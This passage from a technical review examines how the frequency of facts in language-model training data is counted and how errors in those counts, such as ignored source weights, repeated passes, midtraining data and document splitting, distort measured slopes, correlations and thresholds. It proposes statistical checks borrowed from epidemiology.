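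Their most relevant experiment used conditions close to pretraining. They continued training a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, using its original settings and batches of 1,024 sequences. At each step they added text about 36 documents the model had not seen before, a mixture of research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Every version used the same number of tokens about these documents. The "reformulations" in the table are blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers, all written by another language model.

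| Added text | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inferences, multiple choice | Log probability of a stated fact's exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Repeated original | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and reformulations | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Reformulations only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

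Paraphrases were no better than copies, but reformulations were better than both on the multiple-choice questions. The last column measures the probability the model assigns to the exact words that complete a sentence, and values closer to zero are better. Reformulations alone did worse on that measure than repeating the original. Training on copies seems to teach the model the wording, while training on different discussions of the same material seems to help it more with answering questions.

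The reformulations also contained the answers' exact words less often than the originals or the paraphrases did, so a researcher who counted those words would have predicted that the reformulations would teach the least. The gains in accuracy are modest, however, and the advantage depends on the size of the model. In the main experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters gained little from reformulations. The training was also far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining, where copies of a document may be hundreds of thousands of steps apart. The overfitting after 20 exposures in a row is therefore weak evidence of what 20 copies scattered through a whole run would do.

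Smaller-scale tests also suggest that variety in the training text helps. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared Qwen3 models trained on repeated statements of a fact with models trained on restatements, questions and implications. The models trained on varied examples were better at using the fact in new ways.

The kind of variety also matters. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested a model on facts it had read only as statements. When the test asked for the facts in the form of a list, the model got none right. Accuracy rose to 38% when the training data presented 5% of the facts in the forms used to ask for them, even though the tested facts were not in that 5%. With ordinary paraphrases instead, accuracy was 0.3%. Accuracy on a fact can therefore depend on how the training text presents other facts, which a count of the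 fact itself cannot measure.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models improve. This seems to conflict with Lee, Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from reformulations. Both may be true, because a textbook chapter usually adds new explanation and a translation does not.

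### Which count to use

The best count for predicting accuracy probably lies between the exposure count and the number of distinct texts. A simple way to express this is

effective count = D + w(N − D)

where N is the exposure count, D is the number of distinct texts the model processed, and w is the value of a further copy relative to a new text. For B in the standard Pythia model, N is 90 and D is 10. The effective count is 90 if copies are worth as much as new texts (w = 1), 50 if they are worth half as much, and 10 if they are worth nothing. For A it is 90 in every case.

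If accuracy rose by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the effective count, roughly the slope for the largest BLOOM model on TriviaQA, accuracy would be about 2.6 points higher on facts like A than on facts like B with w at one half, and about 9.5 points higher with w at zero. The choice of count would usually matter less, because most facts have far fewer copies per text than B. Using a single value of w is also a simplification, since the experiments suggest that w varies with model size and question type.

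None of the frequency studies discussed so far compares raw and deduplicated counts as predictors for the same model. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia models on both the original and the deduplicated Pile, but ran their frequency experiment only on the models trained on the deduplicated version. They found no clear benefit from deduplication on general benchmarks, which suggests that the deliberate repeats in the Pile did little harm. Those benchmarks can't show whether a model learns a particular fact better from ten articles or from ten copies of one.

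A researcher could use the Pythia models to test directly whether models learn as much from a copy as from a new text. The test would use facts that have the same count in the Pile but appear in different numbers of distinct texts, and compare the standard and deduplicated models on questions about them. If models learn as much from copies, the standard models should do equally well on all of these facts, while the deduplicated models should do better on the facts that appear in more distinct texts. If models learn little from copies, both sets of models should do better on the facts that appear in more distinct texts.

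## How do source weights, repeated passes and document splitting change what a model sees?

Deduplication removes copies that got into a corpus by accident. Developers then add repetition on purpose by giving some sources more weight than others. A researcher who knows the weights can correct a corpus count for them. The expected exposure count of an item is

E = Σ cₛ × eₛ, where eₛ = T × wₛ / nₛ

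The sum is over sources, where cₛ is the item's count in source s, eₛ is the number of epochs on that source, T is the total number of training tokens, wₛ is the source's share of those tokens, and nₛ is the source's size in tokens. For example, a 10-billion-token source that supplies 5% of a 400-billion-token run gets two epochs, so an item that occurs 30 times in it adds 60 to the sum.

### GPT-3's mixture

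OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives the size and weight of each source. Training ran for 300 billion tokens. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the published sizes and weights.

| Source | Tokens | Weight | Epochs, published | Epochs, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
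| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

At the published number of epochs for each source, 100 occurrences in Common Crawl become 44 exposures, and 100 occurrences in Wikipedia become 340. A mention in Wikipedia therefore produces nearly eight times as many exposures as one in Common Crawl, but a plain count over the combined text gives both the same weight.

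The last two columns differ slightly. Rounding can explain the difference for Wikipedia, because "3 billion" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5 billion, but not for WebText2, where even the most favourable rounding gives 3.3 epochs. Exposure counts for items in WebText2 are therefore uncertain by about a fifth, which is small compared with the range of counts in most studies.

The formula also gives only an average. When a source gets less than one epoch, some of its documents never enter training. If OpenAI sampled Common Crawl documents at random without repeating any, a fact stated in only one of them had a 56% chance of never reaching the model, and a fact stated in five had about a 6% chance. Some facts with a corpus count above zero therefore had an exposure count of zero. At 3.4 epochs, the model processed each Wikipedia article three or four times, so none were left out.

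To estimate counts for GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues scaled up counts from OpenWebText by a single factor. A researcher could use the published weights to get a better estimate, by counting in a public counterpart of each source and multiplying each count by the number of epochs for that source. Common Crawl, WebText2 and Wikipedia all have public counterparts. The two book collections are harder to match because the GPT-3 paper describes them only as internet-based. Together they supplied 16% of the training tokens.

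### Does a Pile count already include the repeats?

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) followed GPT-3 in giving extra weight to the sources they considered better. Only two of the 22 sources, a sample of Common Crawl and a collection of GitHub code, get a single pass per epoch. PubMed Central papers get two passes, Project Gutenberg books two and a half, and Wikipedia three. The repeats increase the corpus from 825 to 1,254 gibibytes.

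If the released files contain these repeats, a plain count over the files already reflects the source weights. Otherwise, the researcher has to multiply each source's count by the number of epochs for that source.

The evidence strongly suggests that the copies of the Pile used in these studies already include the repeated passes. Gao and colleagues define a source's weight as its share of the bytes in the final dataset. With repeats, the dataset is 1,347 gigabytes, close to the 1,369 gigabytes that Elazar and colleagues measured in their copy. The token counts also fit. GPT-2's tokenizer produces about 0.29 tokens per byte of the Pile, so the corpus without repeats would have about 260 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues counted 334 billion for Pythia, even though their tokenizer was trained on the Pile and should produce fewer tokens than GPT-2's for the same text.

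Multiplying a count from these files by the epochs would apply the weights twice, so each Wikipedia mention would count nine times. *MiLe Loss* (2023), a paper on a training method, seems to have done something similar. It cut the Pile into sequences of 1,024 tokens, multiplied the number of sequences from each source by that source's published epochs, and used the results as sampling weights for its own models.

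The weights in *MiLe Loss* can be checked by comparing two sources of web text, OpenWebText2 and the Common Crawl sample. In Gao and colleagues' table, OpenWebText2's share of the final dataset is 0.55 times that of the Common Crawl sample. In *MiLe Loss*, its weight is 1.12 times as large. A new tokenizer is unlikely to explain this doubling, because documents in the two sources have similar average lengths. Counting OpenWebText2's two epochs a second time would give 1.11. The same calculation for Books3, which has one and a half epochs, gives 1.00, compared with 1.06 in *MiLe Loss*. If the epochs were counted twice, these models processed much more of the repeated sources than other models "trained on the Pile", and a plain count over the released files would be wrong for them.

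The figure of 825 can also mislead, because it is the best-known size of the Pile but excludes the repeats. Kandpal and colleagues give this size for their copy, but they may have quoted it rather than measured their files. Anyone with a copy can check whether it contains the repeats by searching for a distinctive sentence from an obscure Wikipedia article, which should appear three times if it does and once if it doesn't.

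Document order matters when training stops early. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) reports that the developers shuffled the documents from all sources at random. Training of the standard Pythia models stopped after about 90% of the Pile, so they missed roughly a tenth of every source rather than all of a few sources.

### Later training stages

Many models are now trained on more than one data mixture. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in three stages before any training as an assistant. They first pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on 100 billion tokens of data chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Finally, they trained it on long documents for 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model.

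For pretraining, they also developed quality-aware upsampling, which repeats text that they rate more highly. If documents from the same source get different numbers of passes, the formula needs a count for each level of quality, not just for each source. Counting in the released mixture is simpler.

The later stages make up less than 3% of the tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model, but they can supply most of a model's exposure to particular items. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes a midtraining source of 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics. The developers included this source once in a midtraining mixture of 50 billion tokens, twice in one of 100 billion, and four times in one of 300 billion. A worked problem that appears only in this source has a count of zero in the pretraining corpus, even though a model may have processed it four times.

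Midtraining can also repeat text from pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training text, notes that OLMo 2's midtraining data reuses Wikipedia and peS2o, a collection of research papers, unchanged. A count from the pretraining corpus leaves out these extra passes.

The published figures for midtraining are also approximate. Mathematics makes up 10.8% of the largest mixture, which works out to three passes under the formula rather than four, unless the mixture was larger than 300 billion tokens.

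The final OLMo 2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters each average the weights of four midtrained models, three trained on the mixture of 100 billion tokens and one on the mixture of 300 billion. Together, the four processed the mathematics source ten times, or 2.5 times each on average. It isn't obvious which figure is the exposure count for the averaged model. 2.5 is probably the better choice, because each model contributes only a quarter of the final weights, but researchers should say which figure they use.

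Much of the text in these later stages is synthetic, or written by a language model. The synthetic dataset TinyGSM-MIND supplies about 6.5 billion of the 10.7 billion tokens in OLMo 2's mathematics source. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instructions and "thinking traces", in which a model reasons step by step towards an answer.

Synthetic text can restate material in new words, which makes it hard to count how often that material appears. For example, a dialogue might work out 24 × 18 by adding 20 × 18 and 4 × 18, without ever writing "24 × 18". A search for that expression would miss the dialogue, even though it is useful practice for the problem. Anyone repeating Razeghi and colleagues' study on an OLMo model would need to search the midtraining data as well as the pretraining corpus, and would still miss some of the relevant text.

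### The counts released in October 2026

Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, released counts of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) of up to six tokens for Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3. They made the counts to give a model a table of likely next tokens as an additional input, but the release also partly makes up for the lack of an infini-gram index for Olmo 3.

The counts come from the mixture of about 6 trillion tokens rather than the pool of 9 trillion, so they already include the developers' deliberate repeats. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model stopped about 7% before the end of its pretraining mixture, so its expected exposure counts would be about 7% lower.

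The release covers the pretraining corpus, so a researcher who wants a total for a finished model has to add counts from midtraining and the long-document stage.

N-gram counts also can't show that two names occur far apart in the same document. They can include "Princess Diana", but they don't show whether an article mentions Dante in one paragraph and Florence in the next. They are better suited to studies of arithmetic, where adding up the counts of six-token sequences that begin with one number and contain another gives a co-occurrence count similar to that of Razeghi and colleagues, who used a window of five words.

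For their main experiments, Magnusson and colleagues dropped sequences of four to six tokens that occurred fewer than seven times. They kept only contexts that occurred at least 265 times and, for each, only the 32 most frequent next tokens. These limits make sense for predicting text, but if the released counts were filtered in a similar way, a rare name could appear absent from the corpus.

Magnusson and colleagues point out that counts are often less sensitive than the documents behind them, so they could be shared when the text can't be. If a company with private training data published its n-gram counts, researchers would no longer need a proxy corpus for single terms. But Magnusson and colleagues also warn that counts of long sequences in rare contexts can reveal fragments of the source. A cautious company would probably remove the rarest sequences, which studies of the long tail need.

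### Documents cut into sequences

Cutting documents into training sequences separates some pairs of terms that a whole-document count includes. If a cut is equally likely to fall anywhere, the probability that two mentions d tokens apart end up in the same sequence of L tokens is

1 − d/L

for d up to L, and zero beyond that. In Pythia's sequences of 2,048 tokens, two names 100 tokens apart stay together 95% of the time, but two names 1,500 tokens apart stay together only 27% of the time. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the second figure would be 82%.

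Merullo and colleagues found that this effect is small for OLMo-7B. The slope between whole-document and sequence counts was 0.94 and the correlation was 0.99, which is good evidence that whole-document counts are accurate enough when the training batches aren't available. But both counts came from OLMo's own corpus, so the result doesn't show that a proxy corpus would give similar counts.

Pythia was trained on fixed-length sequences, so a long document was split across many of them. By Gao and colleagues' figures, an average page in the Pile's Common Crawl sample has about 1,300 tokens, while an average book in Books3 has about 160,000, enough to fill almost 80 sequences. If a novel mentions Dante in its first chapter and Florence in its last, a whole-document count includes the pair, although the model never processed the two names together. The effect on common pairs is small, because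 only about one document in 750 is a Books3 book and each book adds at most one to a pair's count. The effect could be large for a rare pair whose few shared documents are mostly books.

Splitting can also make a whole-document count too low. A biography of Dante might mention him and Florence together in 30 different sequences, but WIMBD would count it as one document.

When developers pack short documents into one training sequence, a search of the sequences also counts pairs of names from unrelated articles. Wikipedia articles in the Pile average about 330 tokens, so about six fit in one of Pythia's sequences. Two obscure names rarely end up together this way, but packing can inflate the counts for pairs of very common names.

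### Counts at each point in training

Biderman and colleagues used the ordered training batches to study how the frequency effect develops in the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. For arithmetic, they asked the models to add or multiply two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. They then compared accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared up to that point in training. For TriviaQA, they counted the training sequences that contained all the main entities in a question and its answer.

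In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared only after about 65,000 training steps, or 45% of the run. It was largely absent in smaller models. By that step, the models had processed about 136 billion tokens and had not begun their second pass through the data, so repeated passes can't have caused the correlation.

All the models in this set processed the same text in the same order, so their exposure counts were identical at any given step. Exposure counts therefore cannot explain the differences between large and small models, which is strong evidence that larger models learn more from the same number of exposures. The experiment is weaker evidence that frequency begins to matter at a particular point, because small models and early versions of large ones get few answers right even for common items, so their accuracy varies little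 with frequency.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found similar timing in a study of 12 languages. The correlation was weak after about 42 billion tokens and strong after about 125 billion. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Do later exposures count for more?

An exposure count gives the same weight to text from the start and the end of training. Biderman and colleagues tested this assumption for memorised text. They gave the models 32 tokens from each training sequence and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were spread evenly over training, so the models were no more likely to memorise text they had processed late than text they had processed early.

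Another of their experiments had a different result. They retrained four Pythia models on the last 7% of their data after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. This would reduce the total count of masculine pronouns by only about 7%. Yet all four models gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test that links pronouns to occupations, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. That is a larger change than we would expect from the total counts.

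The two results may differ because a model keeps adjusting its expectations about pronouns throughout training, while it either memorises a passage or doesn't. A model could learn facts in either way. If it learns them as it learns pronouns, a fact in the midtraining data has more influence than its exposure count suggests, and researchers should report counts for the last stage separately.

### The same count in different mixtures

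The other text in a mixture may also affect what a model learns from an exposure. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) argues that changing the mixture can abruptly change how much knowledge a model acquires. The researchers trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on a small, fact-dense dataset mixed with ordinary web text. If the small dataset has S₁ tokens and makes up a share r of a run of S tokens, training passes over it rS/S₁ times, which is the number of epochs in the exposure formula.

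Two runs can therefore give a model the same number of exposures in very different mixtures. Suppose the small dataset has 500 million tokens. It gets four passes whether it makes up 20% of a run of 10 billion tokens or 5% of a run of 40 billion. Every fact has the same exposure count in both runs, but the second contains almost five times as much web text. If the amount learned changes abruptly with the dataset's share, a model could learn most of the facts in one run and few in the other.

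To test this, researchers would have to vary the share while keeping the number of passes fixed. Increasing the share in a run of fixed length also increases the number of passes, so either change could cause an abrupt improvement. Some evidence already suggests that the surrounding text matters. When Lee, Huang and colleagues repeated documents during training, unrelated text in the same batches protected the model from overfitting to the repeated documents.

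To apply their frequency estimates to a second model, Merullo and colleagues scaled them by the ratio of the two models' total training tokens. This method treats 100 exposures in a run of 300 billion tokens as equivalent to 2,000 in a run of 6 trillion. Their results give some reason to doubt it. Simple internal encodings of facts appeared at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B and 2,000 in GPT-J, although OLMo's corpus is several times larger. If relative frequency determined when these encodings appear, OLMo should have needed more co-occurrences than GPT-J.

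## How do errors in the counts change correlations, slopes and thresholds?

Most of the counting errors described so far multiply a count by some factor, as when a search ignores repeated passes over a source. Multiplying a number adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, so one equation can describe errors of this kind:

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ E + a + u

C is the proxy count, E is the exposure count, and the constant a is the error that all items share. The random error, u, differs from item to item and averages zero. Suppose a proxy undercounts everything fivefold (a = −0.7) but contains one item twice as often as that undercount would predict (u = 0.3). If that item has 1,000 exposures, its proxy count is about 400.

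The examples below assume that accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in exposure, roughly the slope for the largest BLOOM model on TriviaQA. Most of the statistical sources come from epidemiology, where researchers have similar trouble measuring what people ate or breathed.

### A factor that all items share

An error that multiplies every count by the same factor, like the scaling factor for GPT-3's counts, moves the accuracy curve sideways without changing its slope, so only claims about specific counts are wrong. If the counts are five times too low, a researcher will report a threshold of 200 exposures for a model that needs 1,000 to answer some kind of question reliably. Anyone who applies the fitted line to real exposure counts will predict accuracy 7 points too high.

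An error that multiplies every count by the same factor matters more when comparing models, because the factor may differ between them. If two models both need 1,000 exposures to learn a fact and a researcher undercounts fivefold for only one, that model will seem to need only 200.

### Random error makes the effect look weaker

Random error flattens the line. The items with the highest proxy counts include many that the proxy overcounts, so their real counts are closer to the average, and so is the model's accuracy on them. The reverse happens at the low end. For a straight-line relationship, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives the measured slope as the real slope multiplied by

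s² / (s² + σ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the exposure counts, and σ is the standard deviation of the random errors. With s = 1, about two-thirds of the exposure counts are within a factor of ten of the middle value. With σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of the proxy counts are within a factor of 3.2 of the right value, ignoring the shared factor. With both of these values, the slope falls to 80% of its real value.

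Correlations are multiplied by the square root of the same fraction. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) traces this result to a formula Spearman published more than a century ago. The table applies both rules to a set of questions with widely spread counts and to a narrow set with s = 0.3, where about two-thirds of the counts might lie between 10 and 40. It assumes bell-shaped distributions and the same scatter around the line in both sets.

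| | Wide set, real counts | Wide set, proxy | Narrow set, real counts | Narrow set, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (points per tenfold rise) | 10 | 8.0 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Performance gap (points) | 35 | 31 | 10.5 | 5.4 |

The same error has little effect in the wide set but removes about three-quarters of the slope in the narrow one. A study of the narrow set would need about 160 questions with real counts, or about 610 with proxy counts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level. A study of a few hundred obscure facts with proxy counts could easily find no frequency effect, even if the effect is as strong for those facts as for others.

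Even a much better proxy can have this problem. If its counts correlate with the real ones at 0.95, as the Pile's do with C4's on TriviaQA questions, its random error is about 0.33 when s is 1. The slope is then 90% of its real value in the wide set but only 45% in the narrow one.

The slope in a narrow set of items depends on how the set was chosen. It is 2.6 when the real counts are close together, as in a benchmark of obscure facts. If a researcher instead starts with a wide set and keeps the items with low proxy counts, the slope stays near 8, because a tenfold difference in proxy count still goes with the same average difference in exposure. The correlation, however, falls to about 0.17 in a group whose proxy counts have a spread of 0.3.

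Adding more questions doesn't correct a slope that is wrong because of errors in the counts. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value. A larger sample can restore the ability to detect an effect, but it may have to be 50 times as large when measurements are unreliable.

Putting items into frequency bands doesn't remove the error either. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* split a million simulated people at various exposure levels and compared those above each cutoff with those below. The estimated effects shrank as measurement error grew, and at the most extreme cutoffs they were erratic despite the large sample. The performance gap also compares extremes, often with far fewer items.

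The formula is exact only for straight lines. When researchers fit an S-shaped curve to right-or-wrong answers, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error* treats the fraction as an approximation that works if the effect is modest or the error is small.

### When random error does not flatten the slope

The calculations above assume that the proxy count varies randomly around the exposure count. Sometimes the exposure count varies around the proxy count instead, for example when developers train on a random part of a corpus that the researcher can search in full. Statisticians call this Berkson error. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022) explain in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds in chronic risk* that it makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

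Apart from deliberate weighting, a count from Olmo 3's 9-trillion-token pool has mostly Berkson error, while a count from the 150-billion-token sample has classical error, which flattens slopes. This is a reason to search the pool rather than the sample, though both are imperfect.

### Sharing the effect with another variable

Random error is more of a problem when a study also controls for difficulty. Suppose accuracy depends only on frequency, but common items also tend to be easy, with a correlation of 0.7 between the logarithm of the exposure count and a precise measure of ease. If the proxy's random error is 0.5 and s is 1, the estimated frequency effect in a regression on both variables will be only 67% of the real one. The estimated effect of ease will be about a quarter as large as the real frequency effect, although the real effect of ease is zero.

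This happens because the measure of ease contains information about the exposure count that the noisy proxy has lost. A study may therefore find that difficulty matters more than frequency partly because it measured difficulty more accurately. This is a particular concern in arithmetic, where researchers can measure the size of a number exactly but can only estimate how often a model processed it.

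### Errors related to the answers

Errors that are related to accuracy can make the frequency effect look weaker or stronger. Heavily repeated sources are a likely cause of such errors. Suppose a proxy gives a rare fact 100 mentions and a common fact 1,000, but the researcher doesn't know that the developers made three passes over a source that contains only one of them.

| Fact in the repeated source | Exposures, rare fact | Exposures, common fact | Measured slope |
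|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| Common fact | 100 | 3,000 | 14.8 points |
| Rare fact | 300 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |

The model learns at the same rate in every row. A plain count will exaggerate the frequency effect if developers repeat sources that mostly cover famous subjects, and understate it if they repeat encyclopedias that cover obscure subjects well.

*Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research* describes a similar problem, in which the error in a reported diet depends on how much the person really eats. Entity linking could cause the same problem if the software recognises famous names more reliably than obscure ones. The proxy counts would then be too spread out, which would make the slope look too shallow.

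A frequency effect can also appear where none exists. Suppose the linker misses many mentions of towns with ambiguous names, and the language model confuses those towns with other things of the same name. Their counts will be too low and the model's answers about them will often be wrong, even if it processed every town equally often during training.

Errors in the counts can be related to the model's accuracy even though researchers usually count before they test the model. In an example that van Smeden and colleagues take from earlier work, people with a strong family history of a disease remember that history more accurately and are also more likely to develop the disease. The errors in their reports are therefore related to the outcome, even if they are asked years in advance.

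Van Smeden and colleagues also warn that random error reduces an estimated effect only on average over many studies. In any one study, chance can make the estimate too large. If researchers publish only the statistically significant results from noisy data, the published effects are likely to be exaggerated.

### Rare items in a small proxy

The random error in a count also depends on its size. Suppose the training text is twelve times the size of the proxy and has the same composition. An item with 12 exposures then has an expected proxy count of one, and if its mentions are independent, the actual count is zero about 37% of the time (e⁻¹, from the Poisson distribution). The last column of the table shows the average estimate if the researcher drops the zeros and multiplies the remaining counts by twelve.

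| Exposure count | Expected proxy count | Chance of a zero | Average estimate without the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 78% | 14 |
| 12 | 1 | 37% | 19 |
| 36 | 3 | 5% | 38 |
| 120 | 10 | under 0.01% | 120 |

Chance omissions hardly matter once an item has more than about a hundred exposures, and the other errors are larger. Below a hundred or so, dropping items with a count of zero makes rare items look both more common and more alike. Items with 3 and 12 exposures, for example, get average estimates of 14 and 19. Dropping the zeros also removes most of the rarest items and leaves only those the proxy overcounted.

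Keeping the zeros creates a different problem, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers often add one to every count, which gives all the missing items the same value, whether they appeared in the training data 20 times or not at all. Putting them in a separate "not found" group avoids giving them a false count, but the group still mixes facts absent from the training data with facts that the proxy missed.

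Real mentions cluster within documents, which makes a count of zero more likely. If the 12 mentions are in three documents, four in each, the chance of a zero count rises from 37% to about 78%.

### How much a good correlation guarantees

A researcher may know how well a proxy correlates with real counts without knowing whether its errors are random. The real correlation between exposure and accuracy then has a range of possible values. If the proxy correlates with the exposure count at p and with accuracy at r, the real correlation lies within

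pr ± √((1 − p²)(1 − r²))

*On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) derives this range from the condition that three correlations must satisfy to be possible together. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a more intuitive derivation. The parts of exposure and accuracy that the proxy predicts contribute pr to the correlation, and the parts it doesn't predict can add or subtract at most the square root. Piérard notes in *Toolkit*, beside an online calculator for the bounds, that they also hold for rank correlations.

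| Proxy with exposure (p) | Proxy with accuracy (r) | Possible real correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | −0.01 to 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | −0.12 to 0.50 |
| 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.13 to 0.92 |

A positive correlation between a proxy count and accuracy guarantees a positive correlation between the true count and accuracy only if p² + r² is greater than 1, where p is the correlation between the proxy and true counts and r is the correlation between the proxy count and accuracy. If p is 0.95, r has to be at least 0.32. Correlations between a count and individual right or wrong answers are often around 0.2, and p would then have to be about 0.98.

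The ends of each range are worst cases. A correlation of 0.32 in the first row would require the proxy's errors to be as closely related to accuracy as mathematically possible. If the errors are purely random, the real correlation is r/p, or 0.63. Researchers who report that figure are assuming that the errors are unrelated to accuracy, and they can't test that assumption with the correlation between the proxy and the real counts.

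### What happens to a threshold

Random error blurs thresholds as well as weakening slopes. For example, a model might always answer correctly above 1,000 exposures and never below. If the proxy's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units and the exposure counts are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the model will be right about 15% of the time on items with a proxy count of 300, half the time at 1,000, and 83% of the time at 3,000. Its accuracy will appear to rise gradually over about two orders of magnitude.

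The apparent threshold then depends on how the researcher defines it. The point where accuracy begins to rise will appear at a count of a few hundred, which is too low, and the point where accuracy reaches 90% will appear at about 4,400, which is too high.

Glasgow and colleagues simulated the first kind of threshold, with air pollution that is harmless below a certain level. They simulated two million men in 100 cities and added random errors to each city's pollution reading. With a true threshold of 8.5 micrograms per cubic metre and the strongest health effect they tried, the best-fitting model had the right threshold in 79 of 100 trials at the lowest level of error. At the highest level, it had the right threshold in only 21 trials and its estimate was too low in 75. When the health effect was very weak, the estimate was also often too high.

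Errors in the counts could affect the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues report for linear representations, which are simple encodings of factual relations inside a language model. Each threshold is the average co-occurrence count above which edits based on the encoding succeeded more than 90% of the time. The threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

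OLMo-7B and GPT-J differ by only a factor of two, and the GPT-J counts come from whole documents rather than batches. On OLMo's corpus, the slope between the two kinds of count is 0.94. If that slope describes raw counts, GPT-J's 2,000 corresponds to about 1,880 in batches, a trivial correction. If it describes the logarithms of the counts, with no constant term, 2,000 corresponds to about 1,270, and most of the difference between the models disappears. Both corrections apply a slope from OLMo's corpus to GPT-J, which was trained on a different one, and a twofold counting error across all pairs would be enough to create or hide the difference.

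Counting methods can't explain the fourfold difference between the two OLMo models in the same way, because both thresholds are based on counts from batches. Model size is the obvious explanation, although Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions from.

Their finding that the threshold stays the same throughout training depends on having the training batches. They tested OLMo-7B at several stages, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. If the text is well mixed, a relation that averages 1,000 co-occurrences at the first stage averages about 49,000 by the last. A researcher who used whole-corpus counts at both stages would find a threshold of about 49,000 at the first stage and 1,000 at the last, and might wrongly conclude that the model had become much better at learning from each mention.

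The thresholds also apply to averages over all the pairs in a relation. If nine pairs co-occur 10 times each and a tenth co-occurs 10,000 times, the average is 1,009, just above the OLMo-7B threshold, although nine of the ten pairs are far below it. The threshold therefore doesn't show that a model needs 1,000 mentions to encode a particular pair.

It is also not a threshold for correct answers. The names of stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text, but the model got 84% of these questions right with five solved examples in the prompt. The edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

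### Checks that a study can run

The simplest check is to count in more than one corpus. *Regression dilution bias* calls repeated measurement with the same imperfect method a reliability study. If two proxies have independent random errors of the same size, the measured slope equals the real slope multiplied by the correlation between the proxies. A measured slope of 8 and a correlation of 0.8 would then imply a real slope of 10.

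Two web corpora probably share many of their errors, which would make the correlation between them too high and the correction based on it too small. Averaging the logarithms of the two counts gives some idea of how independent the errors are. With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, averaging raises the slope from 8 to 8.9 if the errors are independent and leaves it at 8 if they are identical. An unchanged slope could also mean there is little random error, so the proxies should differ as much as possible in source and filtering.

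A validation study, which compares an imperfect measurement with an accurate one, provides much stronger evidence. A researcher who wants to use C4 counts for a closed model could first run the whole study twice on an OLMo model, once with counts from its training batches and once with C4 counts. The difference between the two slopes shows the total effect of the proxy's errors on the slope, including any errors that are related to accuracy. The validation study should use the same questions as the main study, because a proxy can work well for film stars and badly for chemical compounds.

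The results of such a trial can also help correct the main study. One method that van Smeden and colleagues list is regression calibration, which replaces each proxy count with the exposure count predicted for it from the validation data. Another is simulation-extrapolation, in which the researcher adds more random error to see how the result changes. If the proxy's error variance is 0.25, doubling it lowers the slope from 8.0 to 6.7, and tripling it lowers the slope to 5.7. Extending that curve back to zero error gives an estimate of the real slope, which is 10 in this example.

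Both corrections assume that the proxy's errors are about the same size for the closed model as for the OLMo model. The sizes may differ if the closed model's developers used more books or repeated different sources. A comparison with another proxy is an even weaker basis for correction. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends adding sensitivity analyses whenever the reference measurement is imperfect.

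When the source weights are unknown, a researcher can do this by counting each source separately and recalculating the totals under a range of plausible mixtures. The invented towns of Tarnholt and Quillby, for example, have equal totals when the encyclopedia gets five times as many passes as the web text. GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia nearly eight times as many passes as Common Crawl, so a study of a model like GPT-3 shouldn't rely on the order of these two towns. If the slope stays between 8 and 12 under every plausible mixture, the unknown weights are not a serious problem for the study's conclusion.

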